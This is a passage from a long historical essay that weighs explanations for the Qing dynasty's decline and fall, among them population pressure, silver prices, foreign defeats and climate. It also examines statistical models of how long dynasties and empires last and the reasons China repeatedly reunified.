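The deficit is the part of the index most likely to confuse cause and effect, because it includes the cost of fighting rebels. A rebellion raises spending, which raises the deficit and the index. Rebellion and the index would then rise together even if the state of the treasury did not influence whether people rebelled.

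The ten-year lead answers part of this objection, because a deficit in the 1840s cannot be the cost of a war that began in 1851. It is less convincing for the 1850s. Spending on the Taiping war raised the index just before the 1860s, when the Taiping, the Nian rebels of the north and Muslim rebels in the northwest were all fighting the government. Including earlier unrest in the regression does not fully solve the problem, because the deficit reflects how large and expensive a war was, while the count of instability-years treats a year of the Taiping war the same as a year of a small local revolt.

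The method for filling gaps in the data may also exaggerate the lead. Orlandi and colleagues estimated missing values with LOESS, which draws a smooth curve through the known values on both sides. A value for the 1840s may therefore partly reflect events of the 1850s, as in Turchin and Korotayev's smoothed data. This matters less for revenue and spending if most years have recorded figures.

Surpluses cause a different problem, because the paper counts them as negative fiscal distress and describes the index as a plain product. It doesn't mention any rescaling, and its list of supplementary material contains only regression tables. Taken literally, this formula would lower the index in surplus years when the other two pressures rise. Suppose immiseration and elite competition both stand at 1 and the state has a surplus of 10%. The index is 1 × 1 × −0.1 = −0.1. If both pressures double, it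 falls to 2 × 2 × −0.1 = −0.4, so a poorer society with more frustrated aspirants appears more stable. The Qing had surpluses for much of the period between 1681 and 1840, so this could affect more than half of the data.

The researchers may have shifted the figures to make them all positive before multiplying, but then the result depends on how they did it, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one method over another. Adding 1 turns a 10% surplus (−0.1) into 0.9 and a 50% deficit (0.5) into 1.5, so going from that surplus to that deficit raises the index by two-thirds. If they instead set the best year to 0 and the worst to 1, and those years had a 20% surplus and a 60% deficit, the same two values become 0.125 and 0.875, and the index rises sevenfold.

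The index and internal war may also correlate simply because both were low in the first half of the dynasty and high in the second. Many other things increased between 1640 and 1910, including foreign trade. Orlandi and colleagues count 140 data points, from five variables over 28 decades, but each regression has at most 28 observations, and neighboring decades resemble each other.

To see roughly how much this could matter, suppose that in both series the correlation between one decade and the next is 0.8 (an invented figure). By a standard correction, the 28 decades then carry about as much information as six independent ones. The correlation between the two series would have a *p*-value of roughly 0.1 instead of 0.00002, and most researchers would not call it significant. The two series do share more than a rising trend, since the index fell after its peak and unrest eventually fell too,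 but this rise and fall happened only once.

### Counting unrest

The finding that drought and famine had no effect depends partly on how one counts unrest. In *Mining Chinese Historical Sources At Scale*, Keller, Shiue and Yan (2024) trained a language model to identify reports of unrest in the *Veritable Records*, the official chronicle of the Qing court. They found more than 58,000 events, compared with 57 conflicts in the index study. In their data by prefecture and month, unrest was more common when grain was expensive and when the weather was extremely wet or dry.

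The effects were small. Keller and colleagues estimated that a 10% higher grain price goes with only about 0.3% more unrest (the paper's text gives 3.3%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point). The study is also weaker evidence about weather than it seems, because they assumed that bad weather and high prices cause unrest and used the correlation to validate their count of unrest. Three older counts showed almost no relationship with extreme weather at the national level.

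Regional evidence suggests why a national average could miss the effect of drought. On the North China Plain, Xiao et al. (2015) found many more revolts in dry decades than in wet ones. But the link between climate and revolt appeared only around 1800, once cropland per head had fallen to a dangerous level. This supports Orlandi and colleagues' argument that natural disasters are more dangerous to a state already under pressure, although their regression would tend to miss this effect.

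### The silver explanation

The strongest rival to the population account is monetary. Ordinary people earned and spent copper coins, but the government fixed most taxes in silver, which China hardly produced. *Silver Inflow into China from 1550 to 1830 and its Impact* estimates that the country imported about 560 million taels of silver over those 280 years. Between 1800 and 1850 the price of silver in copper coins more than doubled.

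Suppose a household owes one tael in tax and earns 50 coins a day. It must work 20 days to pay the tax when a tael costs 1,000 coins, and 40 days when a tael costs 2,000. Its land and official tax bill are the same in both cases, so land per head does not reflect the loss.

In 2018 the economist Hongjun Zhao, who also co-wrote the index study, and two colleagues had linked revolts under the Qing to the supply of silver. According to Orlandi and colleagues' summary, they found that climate shocks had no significant effect on the likelihood of revolt, and that interruptions in the silver supply did more to cause revolts by unsettling prices and weakening the state. *American Silver Inflow and the Price Revolution in Qing China* (Zhao 2016) found that imports of American silver had helped to raise grain prices in northern China, after allowing for weather and population. Plentiful silver could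 therefore hurt people who bought food, even though taxpayers suffered when silver was scarce. Orlandi and colleagues discuss this account, but they did not include the price of silver in their regressions alongside drought, famine and foreign war, so their results do not show that the index predicts unrest better than silver does.

*A Thirst for Silver* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. From 1757 to 1842 the Qing confined Western sea trade to the port of Canton, which received about 93% of the country's net silver imports in the early nineteenth century. After 1810, wars of independence in Spanish America cut Mexican silver production by more than half within a decade. If silver mattered, counties that were hard to reach from Canton should have suffered most. The researchers mapped 75 trade routes from a 1792 merchants' handbook to estimate each county's travel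 costs, and compared about 1,500 counties between 1801 and 1840.

Silver prices rose more in the provinces that were harder to reach, and unrest followed the same pattern. When the price of silver rose three percentage points faster than usual, a remote county had about 24% more unrest than an accessible one. The effect was larger where taxes were heavier, and weak or absent near China's few silver mines. Travel costs to Beijing, Nanjing or other ports did not produce the same result, nor did travel costs to Canton before 1757.

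The government's revenue also tended to fall when silver became more expensive, and it granted less tax relief overall, though a larger share went to the remote counties. A foreign shock thus increased both popular hardship and fiscal distress without any change in population, but it did so through China's own tax rules. Chen and colleagues calculate that opening more ports would have helped only a little, while equalizing taxes per head across regions would have helped much more.

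This is stronger causal evidence than the index study offers, because events in Mexico had nothing to do with crowding in China. But it covers a narrower question. The data end eleven years before the Taiping war, and most of the incidents involved dozens or hundreds of people. The method compares counties, so it cannot show how much the silver shortage raised unrest nationwide. The Taiping revolt also began in a place that fits the theory poorly, on a river route to Canton, where the shortage should have been relatively mild.

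The two explanations can be combined. A family with three mu per person had less to spare than one with eight, so a doubling of its real tax burden was more likely to ruin it. The price of silver would then help explain why unrest increased after 1800, when most of the decline in land per head had already happened. Neither study tested land per head and the price of silver against each other.

### Foreign pressure

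Many historians blame the fall of the Qing on foreign powers. Britain defeated it in 1842, Britain and France in 1860, and Japan in 1895. Orlandi and colleagues object that foreign wars were also frequent in the seventeenth century, when the dynasty survived them, and that in the nineteenth century foreign wars began to increase no earlier than internal ones.

But their measure is a poor guide to foreign pressure because it counts 55 external conflicts by length alone. A year of successful conquest in Central Asia has the same weight as a year of defeat by the British navy. The Qing won most of their early wars, but later lost territory, money and prestige through defeats.

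The index also includes some of the effect of those defeats. Payments to the victors count as government spending, so they raise the deficit and therefore fiscal distress, which Orlandi and colleagues class as an internal cause. The surpluses ended around 1840, during the First Opium War with Britain, and the researchers accept that unsuccessful foreign wars after 1830 did much to raise fiscal distress. Including the deficit in the index would have made a separate effect of foreign war harder to detect.

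The first war with Britain also disrupted the region where the Taiping revolt began. The treaty of 1842 opened Shanghai and other ports, which drew trade away from Canton and left many porters and boatmen in the south without work. This helps to explain why the revolt began where it did, whereas the amount of land per person and the distance from Canton do not.

Foreign pressure also makes the Qing an imperfect example of a unified empire. It had no equal in its region in 1790, but from 1842 it faced powers that could send forces to its coast and defeat it. Its last seventy years are therefore weaker evidence of how a state without rivals decays than its earlier history is.

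### From the Taiping war to 1911

The index peaked in the 1840s, but the dynasty did not fall until some sixty years later. In between, the pressure eased as war reduced the population, the court created more posts, and the pass rate in the metropolitan examination recovered to 5.5% in 1890. The index never returned to its early level, as Orlandi and colleagues point out, but the Qing still survived the highest stress in its history and fell when stress was lower.

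Their regression could not have explained the fall in any case, because it predicts the amount of internal war rather than whether a dynasty falls. A dynasty falls only once, so data from a single dynasty cannot show what level of stress causes a fall.

The index of elite competition, the number of people per degree, also fails just before the dynasty's end. The court held its last metropolitan examination in 1904 and abolished the system the following year. With no new degrees, the index has no finite value. Abolition shocked the elite because it closed the career for which educated families had prepared their sons for centuries. Structural-demographic theory could probably account for that shock, but this index cannot measure it.

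The silver shortage does not explain 1911 either. *Trade Effects of Silver Price Fluctuations in 19th-Century China* (2020) finds that the main shocks between 1867 and 1910 were falls in the price of silver, which strongly affected imports and exports. Cheap silver also made it harder for the Qing to pay the huge indemnity it owed after 1901, which was due in gold.

Orlandi and colleagues rely on historical narrative for the final collapse. The commanders who had saved the dynasty from the Taiping and other rebels took power from civil officials, and military leaders kept much of the revenue that the court needed for industry. In 1911 people in Sichuan protested against a plan to nationalize local railways and give foreign banks control of them. The government's attempt to suppress the protests helped set off a mutiny among soldiers at Wuchang, and one province after another broke away. The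 last emperor abdicated in February 1912. In its final stage the Qing lost control of its armies and provinces, much as the Han and the Tang had.

Orlandi and colleagues compare this with Russia, where the population grew from under 5 million in 1613 to more than 60 million in 1860. The tsars faced peasant unrest and a growing number of radicals, but the reforms of the 1860s reduced the tension, and Russia avoided a civil war on the scale of the Taiping Rebellion. The Romanov dynasty fell in 1917, during the First World War. Both dynasties outlasted their mid-century crises by about fifty years, the Romanovs through reform and the Qing by winning a civil war. Orlandi and colleagues argue that foreign rivals played a large part in both collapses.

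## Regular cycle, ageing or chance

Quite different processes can produce states that last about two centuries on average, and a list of fallen dynasties cannot by itself show which process was at work. The similar durations of the Tang (289 years), Ming (276) and Qing (268) suggest that a Chinese dynasty has a natural life span of a little under three centuries, but they are not enough to establish it.

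### Three processes with the same average

If dynasties follow a regular cycle, most of them should fall at about the same age. If they age, the hazard (the chance that a dynasty that has survived so far will fall in the next year) rises over time, although some will still fall young and others will last for centuries. If the hazard is constant, an old dynasty is as likely to fall in the next year as a young one.

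If the hazard is constant, the share of states that last at least *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the mean life. With a mean of 220 years, the hazard is 1 in 220, or about 0.45% a year, and the share still standing after 300 years is e^(−300/220), or about 26%. A historian could correctly say that such states last about two centuries on average, even though they were no more likely to fall at that age than at any other.

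The next table gives the share of states still standing under each process. The mean life is 220 years in every column. The regular cycle has a standard deviation of 40 years (an invented figure), and the hazard for ageing states rises in proportion to their age.

| Years since founding | Regular cycle | Ageing | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 85% | 63% |
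| 200 | 69% | 52% | 40% |
| 300 | 2% | 23% | 26% |
| 500 | 0% | 2% | 10% |

Almost the same share of states survive to 300 years whether they age or face a constant risk of collapse. The difference is much larger at 50 years, when 4% of the ageing states have fallen, compared with 20% of those facing a constant risk. Any test between the two therefore depends heavily on short-lived states, which historians are also the most likely to omit from their lists.

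China has had too few unified dynasties to settle whether they follow a regular cycle, weaken with age or fall by chance. There are eight if the Han before and after its interruption count as two and the brief union under the Jin is left out. They lasted 171 years on average, but the Qin, the Sui and the Yuan fell too early to fit a regular cycle well. If a dynasty were equally likely to fall at any age, eight dynasties would still have lifetimes at least this similar about one time in five.

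### The life spans of empires

In 2011, Samuel Arbesman studied a larger sample of 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, using dates compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the data and reports a mean life of 220 years and a good fit to a constant hazard. Nine of the 41 empires in the reprinted table (22%) lasted more than 300 years, close to the 26% expected from a constant hazard with that mean.

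The fit is worse for short-lived empires. Only two of the 41 lasted 50 years or less, whereas a constant hazard would predict about eight. New empires may have been safer than older ones, or Taagepera's table may leave out empires that broke up while still growing, because it dates each empire from its "adulthood".

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their mean life was 298 years, with a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210. Under a constant hazard, the standard deviation should equal the mean and the median should be about 207, so the match is close. A standard test found no significant departure from a constant hazard (*p* = 0.71), although the *p*-value is too high because Ciliberti estimated the mean from the same data. The sample also treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts every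 Chinese dynasty separately.

Two papers looked at China directly, and both drew conclusions that their own numbers do not support. *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2012) fitted the lifetimes of 31 Chinese dynasties to a formula in which the hazard is proportional to *t*^(*m*−1). The hazard rises with age if *m* is above 1 and is constant if *m* is 1. The paper found *m* = 0.999 for China, which means an almost constant hazard, but still described an ageing process because engineers use the same formula for materials that wear out. Its 28 Egyptian dynasties do show some ageing, with an *m* of 1.423, which makes the hazard at 200 years about a third higher than at 100.

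In *Bilinear effect in complex systems*, Lam, Bellavia and colleagues (2010) concluded instead that a dynasty grows more stable once it has survived for 57 years. They ranked 31 Chinese dynasties by length and found that each outlasted the next shorter one by about 3.6 years below the 57-year mark and about 22 years above it. But lifetimes would also spread out in this way if the risk of falling were the same at every age, because few dynasties are left at high ages and their falls come further apart. At a constant risk, 31 dynasties with a mean life of 98 years, the average in Chen, Tseng and colleagues' list, would have expected gaps of about 4 years below the mark and 22 years above it.

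The main evidence for ageing comes from a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), they analyzed 324 pre-modern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that a second database of 291 states showed the same pattern. The pattern also held when they excluded dynasties, which tend to be shorter-lived than other states. The researchers also tried both early and late estimates for disputed dates.

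This study is larger and more careful than Arbesman's, but its weak point is again the youngest states. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) reports that the main database includes only states whose institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. That is a reasonable definition of a state, but it tends to exclude regimes that died with their founders. If enough of them are missing, young states will look safer than they were, and the hazard will seem to rise with age even if it was constant. Kemp also notes that an "end" in the database can be anything from a full collapse to a coup that replaced one ruling family with another.

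The levelling-off after 200 years is also ambiguous, because fragile states tend to fall sooner and leave a sturdier group behind. Suppose half of all new states face a 1% chance of falling each year and the other half 0.2%, so that the average risk starts at 0.6%. After 200 years, 14% of the fragile states and 67% of the sturdy ones remain, and the average risk has dropped to 0.33%, though no state has become any safer. This drop could offset the effect of ageing, so individual states could go on ageing after 200 years while the average stayed flat.

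Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, takes it as a sign of ageing that no Chinese dynasty in the past two millennia lasted much beyond 300 years. This is weak evidence, because the same pattern could easily arise by chance. If the 31 dynasties had a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of ending at any age, and their actual mean duration of 98 years, there would be a 23% chance that none reached 300.

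Other evidence comes from tracking individual societies over time. Kemp reports that, shortly before a collapse, populations of the first European farmers and of Pueblo farmers in the American Southwest recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts. The Pueblo crises came around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, at intervals of 190, 255 and 140 years. Slower recovery is consistent with a loss of resilience. This evidence does not depend on which states a researcher chooses to list, but neither society was an empire.

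None of these samples isolates states without rivals. Ciliberti attributes the constant hazard to competition, since an empire must keep adapting to its neighbors and past survival gives it no protection. That explanation cannot apply to an empire with no equal in its region. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reports a simulation of Old World states in which rivals annexed about 70% of states and internal pressures brought down the other 30%, including all of the largest empires. These pressures built up over about 200 years in states that formed after an earlier collapse. The simulation assumes this mechanism, so it is not evidence that real empires aged. It does show that a sample of mostly conquered states could show no sign of ageing even if the few empires without rivals decayed on a regular schedule.

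### Cold, drought, nomads and disease

If the timing of collapse is largely a matter of chance, the weather is a likely source of that chance. The geographers Harry Lee and David Zhang have long argued that cold periods brought down Chinese populations and governments. Cold shortens the growing season. Farmers in the lower Yangzi valley could grow two rice crops a year in the warm mid-sixteenth century but not in the cold seventeenth. *A tale of two population crises in recent Chinese history* (Lee and Zhang, 2012) compared the cold seventeenth and nineteenth centuries with the warmer eighteenth.

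| Average number per year | Cold centuries | Warm century | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | 2.11 | 0.79 | 2.7 |
| Rebellions | 1.12 | 0.33 | 3.4 |
| Great famines | 0.39 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| Epidemics | 0.71 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Droughts with over 1,000 casualties | 0.26 | 0.04 | 6.5 |

The differences are large, but the comparison covers only three centuries, and in the warm one the Qing was also young, solvent and well run. A further analysis by decade found that poor harvests were associated with more war, but Lee and Zhang measured harvests partly by the price of rice, which war can raise. The same analysis linked higher temperatures to more drought, the reverse of what they expected. They do cite their own earlier work on a longer period, which found that five of the last millennium's six cold phases coincided with a fall in population.

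The end of the Ming is their best case. Between 1637 and 1643 a drought spread over 23 provinces, and parts of the north had no rain for five years. About 1.2 million people died. In the 1640s China had 75 wars, 52 of them rebellions.

The Qing survived far worse disasters than the Ming drought. Floods and famine killed about 11 million people in the northern province of Hebei in 1810 and 1811. By Lee and Zhang's figures, that was about 3% of the empire's population, compared with little more than 1% in the Ming drought. Another 15 million died in the floods of 1849, and 13 million in the drought of 1876–1878. None of these disasters ended the dynasty, which fell in a decade with no comparable catastrophe. Climate may still have mattered by weakening the state. After 1800, for example, the public granaries held 24% less grain than in the 1790s. But anyone who blames drought for the fall of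 the Ming also has to explain why the Qing outlived larger disasters, and the answer must lie in the condition of the state.

Explanations based on nomads have the same difficulty. Lee and Zhang argue that the cold also ruined pasture and pushed the Manchus to attack the Ming. That is plausible, but steppe peoples raided China in many periods when no dynasty fell. The Qing conquered the last independent steppe power on its borders in the 1750s, so nomads cannot explain the rebellions of the nineteenth century or the revolution of 1911.

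Epidemics are the least supported of the proposed causes. They were only 1.5 times as common in the cold centuries, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The worst outbreaks also tended to come late in a crisis. China had 15 outbreaks in the 1640s and 23 in the 1860s, after war and famine had driven people from their homes. Disease made these crises deadlier, but there is little sign that it started them.

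### Did China's population press on its land?

Both secular-cycle theory and the climate account assume that the Chinese population had grown close to the limit of its food supply. Many historians long took this for granted, but in the 1990s the demographers James Lee and Wang Feng challenged it, arguing that Chinese families had kept their numbers below that limit by choice. Married women had six children or fewer on average, compared with 7.5 to 9 in Western countries before contraception. Almost a quarter of men were still unmarried at 30, and families killed perhaps a tenth of newborn girls. On this view, the famines and rebellions of the nineteenth century were failures of politics and organization. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz made the related point that a civil war does not prove that a country had been overpopulated.

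The geographer Harry Lee (2014), in *Climate-induced agricultural shrinkage and overpopulation in late imperial China*, tried to settle the dispute by estimating the grain available per person. He multiplied the area of farmland by a maximum yield of 161 kg per mu, adjusted the result for the quality of each year's harvest, and divided it by the population. He took 200 kg a year as the minimum a person needed.

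| Period | Grain per person | Wars per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1730–1811 | Over 250 kg | 0.74 |
| 1812–1845 and 1869–1910 | 200–250 kg | 1.09 |
| 1846–1868 | Under 200 kg | 4.96 |

Famines and epidemics became more common when grain fell below 250 kg, but wars increased sharply only below 200 kg. This suggests a threshold, which would help explain why decades of growing pressure before 1850 produced only local revolts. But the category below 200 kg is a single 23-year period that includes the Taiping and Nian rebellions, so the evidence for a threshold comes from one case. Fighting also destroys crops, so the rebellions may have caused some of the shortage. In Lee's favor, his estimate had already fallen to 200 kg by 1845, six years before the Taiping war.

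The result depends heavily on assuming that the maximum yield stayed the same, even though farmers were planting more maize and sweet potatoes and working their fields more intensively. Lee argues that diminishing returns and soil erosion cancelled most of the gain. If yields rose by 30% over the period, his figure of 200 kg for 1845 becomes 260 kg, which he would class as normal.

Lee argues that climate was an important cause of the shortage, since total grain output was 11% lower in 1840–1890 than in 1730–1770. But grain per person fell by half, so by his own figures population growth accounts for more than four-fifths of that decline. He also compared population growth across provinces and counties and found that temperature usually predicted it better than crowding did. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because he used one temperature series for the whole country and only four time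 periods, so the data for hundreds of counties contain only four temperature values.

James Lee and Wang Feng are probably right that Chinese families limited births, but this does not show that they limited births enough, since the population still grew much faster than the farmland. Settling the disagreement requires knowing how much more food each field produced, and nobody has good yearly figures for that. Structural-demographic theory does not strictly require starvation, because rents can rise and wages fall well before people go hungry. The climate account is more vulnerable to their argument because it requires a population with so little to spare that a cooler decade could cause famine.

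### How crises end

Even a perfect measure of pressure would not predict what happens when the pressure peaks. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 168 historical crises (not Ciliberti's 168 empires). It scores each crisis by how many of 15 harmful outcomes it involved, such as civil war, assassination of the ruler or loss of population. The scores vary widely. In France in the late sixteenth century, civil wars, massacres, famine and disease killed more than 3 million people, an assassin killed the king and the dynasty ended. Other crises produced only an uprising or a palace coup.

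Hoyer and colleagues compare this to a ginkgo leaf, whose narrow stem opens into a broad fan. They acknowledge that structural-demographic theory does not predict which outcome will follow. The theory may therefore correctly identify when a state is in danger but be of little use for predicting whether it will fall.

Hoyer and colleagues single out four societies that showed early signs of a serious crisis but escaped the worst of it: the early Roman Republic, England in the first half of the nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era, around 1900. In Rome the patricians gradually opened high office to plebeians. Britain widened the vote in 1832 and ended its tariffs on imported grain in 1846. Alexander freed the serfs in 1861. Hoyer and colleagues say that, besides making concessions, governments also used force against dissent and drew on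 their control of colonies.

These cases show that high pressure need not end in breakdown, but they cannot show that reform prevented it. Hoyer and colleagues chose them because they turned out well. A test of reform's effect would also have to include governments that tried reform and fell anyway, such as the Ming after Zhang Juzheng and the Qing, which began setting up elected assemblies shortly before 1911.

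Averted crises also make the theory harder to refute, because supporters can count a war that follows high pressure as a success and credit reform if peace holds. Also, none of the four was a unified empire. All had foreign rivals, which gave their elites a strong reason to settle domestic quarrels.

### Beyond the farming economy

Industry breaks the link between a growing population and falling wages. Output per worker can rise for generations while the population grows, and a modern civil war rarely kills enough people to push up wages. The three pressures can still arise, but from other causes. Wages may lag behind output because of technology, trade or weak unions. Universities can produce more graduates than there are good jobs, and a government that can borrow may run deficits for decades without being considered bankrupt.

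In *State Crisis Theory*, Hartley (2024) distinguishes crises of scarcity from crises of sufficiency. Scarcity crises come from diminishing returns, as on crowded farmland. Sufficiency crises happen while a society is getting richer. New wealth undermines old elites, workers gather in cities where they can organize, and some individuals become so rich that the state can no longer restrain them. Hartley points out that researchers have rarely separated the two, although they explain them differently.

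Population growth sets the pace of a secular cycle, but nothing comparable sets the pace of a crisis of sufficiency. If modern societies go through cycles at all, there is no reason to expect those cycles to last two or three centuries, and nothing as automatic as a fall in population relieves the pressure. Researchers also have to choose new measures, which gives them more freedom to find a pattern that fits.

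### Forecasts for modern states

Forecasts remove some of that freedom. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He cited stagnant wages, a surplus of people with advanced degrees and rising public debt. He added that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak might be due around 2020.

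In 2020 Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against an international archive of political events and found that demonstrations and riots had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. The largest American protests in decades also took place that year, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying an election. Hoyer and colleagues call the forecast "lamentably accurate", though Turchin is a co-author.

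Turchin deserves credit for naming a direction, a place and a date in advance. How much the success supports his theory depends on how likely it was anyway. If the theory gave a 90% chance of rising unrest and a sceptic would have given 50%, the result multiplies the odds of the theory against the sceptic's view by 1.8, which is a modest gain. Protest also increased in the 2010s in many countries outside the forecast, including Chile and much of the Arab world, so smartphones or the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis may have contributed everywhere. Ruling out these explanations would require showing that countries with low structural pressure stayed calmer.

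The forecast also mixed two theories. The expected peak in 2020 came from the fifty-year fathers-and-sons cycle, which rests on only three earlier peaks in the American case. Unrest did follow, but no government in the United States or western Europe lost control of its territory. The forecast is therefore some evidence that the theory can predict discontent in a rich country, but very little evidence that it can predict the fall of a state.

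Simpler models have predicted modern instability well without using the theory's three pressures. In 2010 Goldstone and several colleagues published one that used only regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighboring countries and official discrimination against minorities. It predicted which countries would suffer serious instability two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. Partial democracies with bitter factional politics were at greatest risk.

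Orlandi and Turchin plan to check their forecast for Japan in 2035. It should be a fairer test than the American one because they fixed their measures in advance. Japan is also a useful case because its population is shrinking, so crowding cannot be the cause of any unrest there.

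## Why unity returned in China and not in Europe

Population pressure, a surplus of would-be elites and an empty treasury may explain why an empire breaks up, but the pieces could then survive as separate countries, as they did in western Europe after Rome. An explanation of reunification has to show why the separate states could not last.

### Two regions of similar size

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) compares China proper, the farmland south of the Great Wall (about 2.8 million square kilometres), with Europe west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste (about 2.5 million). A single authority ruled China proper for 1,008 of the first 1,800 years AD, or 56%. Europe had 37 states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300, and after Rome no ruler held a large part of it for more than a few decades. These counts of states are probably too low, since the Holy Roman Empire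 alone may have contained 1,000 sovereign territories.

The number of years China was united depends on how much of the country a ruler must hold. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) gives 1,142 years of unity out of 2,132 between 221 BC and 1911, or 54%. When Ko and colleagues count capital cities, they use 1,418 years for the same period, or 67%. By either count, China was united more often than not but was divided for many centuries.

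Turchin (2009), in *A theory for formation of large empires*, counts fifteen unifications of China, some of them only partial. Eight began in the northwest, three in the Yellow River region and three in the northeast. Only the Ming unification did not begin in the north. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues classify all ten dynasties that held most or all of China proper as northern, including the Ming, because they count any dynasty that began north of the Yangtze. The Ming founder was born north of the river but conquered the country from Nanjing, on its southern bank. By either count, the north produced nearly all of China's unifiers, although the south was richer by about the year 1000.

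### One-sided and many-sided threats

Ko and colleagues attribute both the unity and the northern capitals to the nomads of the steppe, the grassland beyond the Great Wall. Nomad cavalry could outmaneuver Chinese infantry. After a defeat, the nomads could retreat with their herds, and they left no cities to capture. China could contain them but could not end the threat until the eighteenth century. Mountains, jungle and sea protected China's other sides. Western Europe was farther from the steppe but open to attack from more directions, by Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east.

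The model represents a continent as a line of length 1, with people spread evenly along it. An attack has strength Λ at the frontier and weakens steadily as it moves inland, to Λ − *αt* at distance *t*. An army of strength *M* costs *θM*² and weakens with distance from the capital, to *M* − *βt*². Rulers must protect at least a share *δ* of the continent or face revolution. A state can survive only if its taxes cover the cost of its army.

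The following example uses invented numbers (*α* = 10, *β* = 40, *θ* = 1, *δ* = 80%) and total taxes of 100. If two states divide the continent, each collects 50.

| Situation | Army needed | Cost | Taxes | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler, attack of 10 from one side | 8 | 64 | 100 | +36 |
| Two states, same attack: the exposed state | 8 | 64 | 50 | −14 |
| One ruler, attacks of 5 from both sides | 10.4 | 108 | 100 | −8 |
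| Two states, same attacks: each state | 4 | 16 | 50 | +34 |

When the attack comes from one side, a single ruler places the capital a fifth of the way along the line, where the attack has weakened to 8, and matches it there. If the continent is divided, the exposed state needs the same army but has only half the taxes. When attacks come from both sides, a single ruler must defend both ends from the middle. The army loses 6.4 of its strength on the way to either edge of the protected area, where it still has to match an attack of 4. An empire that could afford to stop an attack of 10 from one side therefore cannot afford to stop two attacks of 5. Two smaller states can, because each has its capital near its own frontier. (Rivalry between them would add to their costs.)

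The model fits the location of China's capitals. Chang'an (modern Xi'an) and Beijing, both near the northern frontier, served as the capital for 1,187 of the 1,418 years of unity. Under the Han, only about 4% of the population lived in the region around Chang'an.

The model does not fully explain reunification. It takes the number of states as given and determines whether they could pay for their defense. It does not describe how two states become one, and it excludes the possibility that a sheltered state helps pay for an exposed neighbor's army. It also does not cover the Yuan and Qing, outside enemies who came from beyond the Great Wall and unified China by conquering it.

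### Nomad attacks and unity, decade by decade

To test the argument, Ko and colleagues recorded for each decade from 220 BC to 1839 whether one regime ruled China and how many times nomads attacked its central plain. The average was 2.5 attacks per decade. Each extra attack was associated with a chance of unity 1.2 percentage points lower in the same decade but about 2 points higher in the next. This small net gain accumulates because a united country usually stays united into the next decade. One more attack in every decade would eventually raise the chance of unity by 6.3 points, or by 8.3 points under a second method that also allows unity to affect the number of attacks.

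These estimates are less secure than they look. The 6.3-point figure comes from the version with no control variables. Ko and colleagues describe their results as stable when they add controls, but applying their own formula to those versions gives a long-run effect of about 3.7 points after controlling for climate, a time trend and periods when nomads ruled the north, and about 1.6 points after also controlling for whether an empire dominated the steppe. The significance tests they report with the two headline estimates show that past attacks help to predict unity, but not that the long-run effect is positive.

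With all the controls included, the long-run chance of unity is about 43 percentage points higher when a steppe empire exists. Ko and colleagues take this as further support, since a steppe empire was a greater threat than scattered tribes. But unity in China may have helped to create steppe empires, which would explain part of the correlation.

### Mirror empires

Turchin argues that Chinese states and nomad confederations pushed each other to grow. Herders are hard to tax because they fight well and can move their wealth, and a ruler cannot store livestock like grain. A nomad leader who wanted to hold many tribes together therefore had to get resources from farmers, by robbing them, extorting tribute from their rulers or controlling trade routes. As Chinese states grew, nomads had to cooperate on a larger scale to get these resources. Their larger confederations in turn put pressure on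 farming states to grow.

In this "mirror-empires" model, each side's growth drives the other's. Turchin points out that great powers often rose on both sides of the frontier at about the same time. He pairs the Xiongnu confederation with the Qin and Han, the Turks with the Sui and Tang, and the Mongols with the Song. The third pair fits the model badly, because China was divided among three states when Genghis Khan united the Mongols in 1206 and began building the largest steppe empire in history.

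Turchin also found that more than sixty empires reached at least a million square kilometres between 3000 BC and AD 1800, and that over 90% of them arose within or next to the belt of dry land from the Sahara to the Gobi. But the same belt includes or borders some of the oldest farming regions, such as Egypt and Mesopotamia, where states had more time to grow. We therefore cannot tell from location alone whether nomads caused this pattern.

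A later simulation in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) placed competing states on a realistic map of Africa and Eurasia. Warfare spread from the steppe and eliminated states whose people cooperated poorly. The simulation reproduced much of the historical pattern of where large states formed, but not the sudden rise of the very largest, such as the Han and Roman empires.

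The mirror-empires theory explains the size of empires better than their reunification. After a collapse, the process can start again as long as farmers and nomads still face each other, but the theory doesn't determine how long that takes. It also doesn't guarantee that a single state will win on the farming side, since two or three large states could also hold the frontier.

### The north China plain

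In 1997, Jared Diamond popularized the explanation that mountains, forests and an indented coast divided Europe, while China's geography made it easier to unite. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China proper lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues accept this but argue that the location of the mountains matters more than their total area. The Alps and Pyrenees separate the core regions of western Europe from one another, whereas China's highest land lies in the south and west, away from the large, fertile plain in the north.

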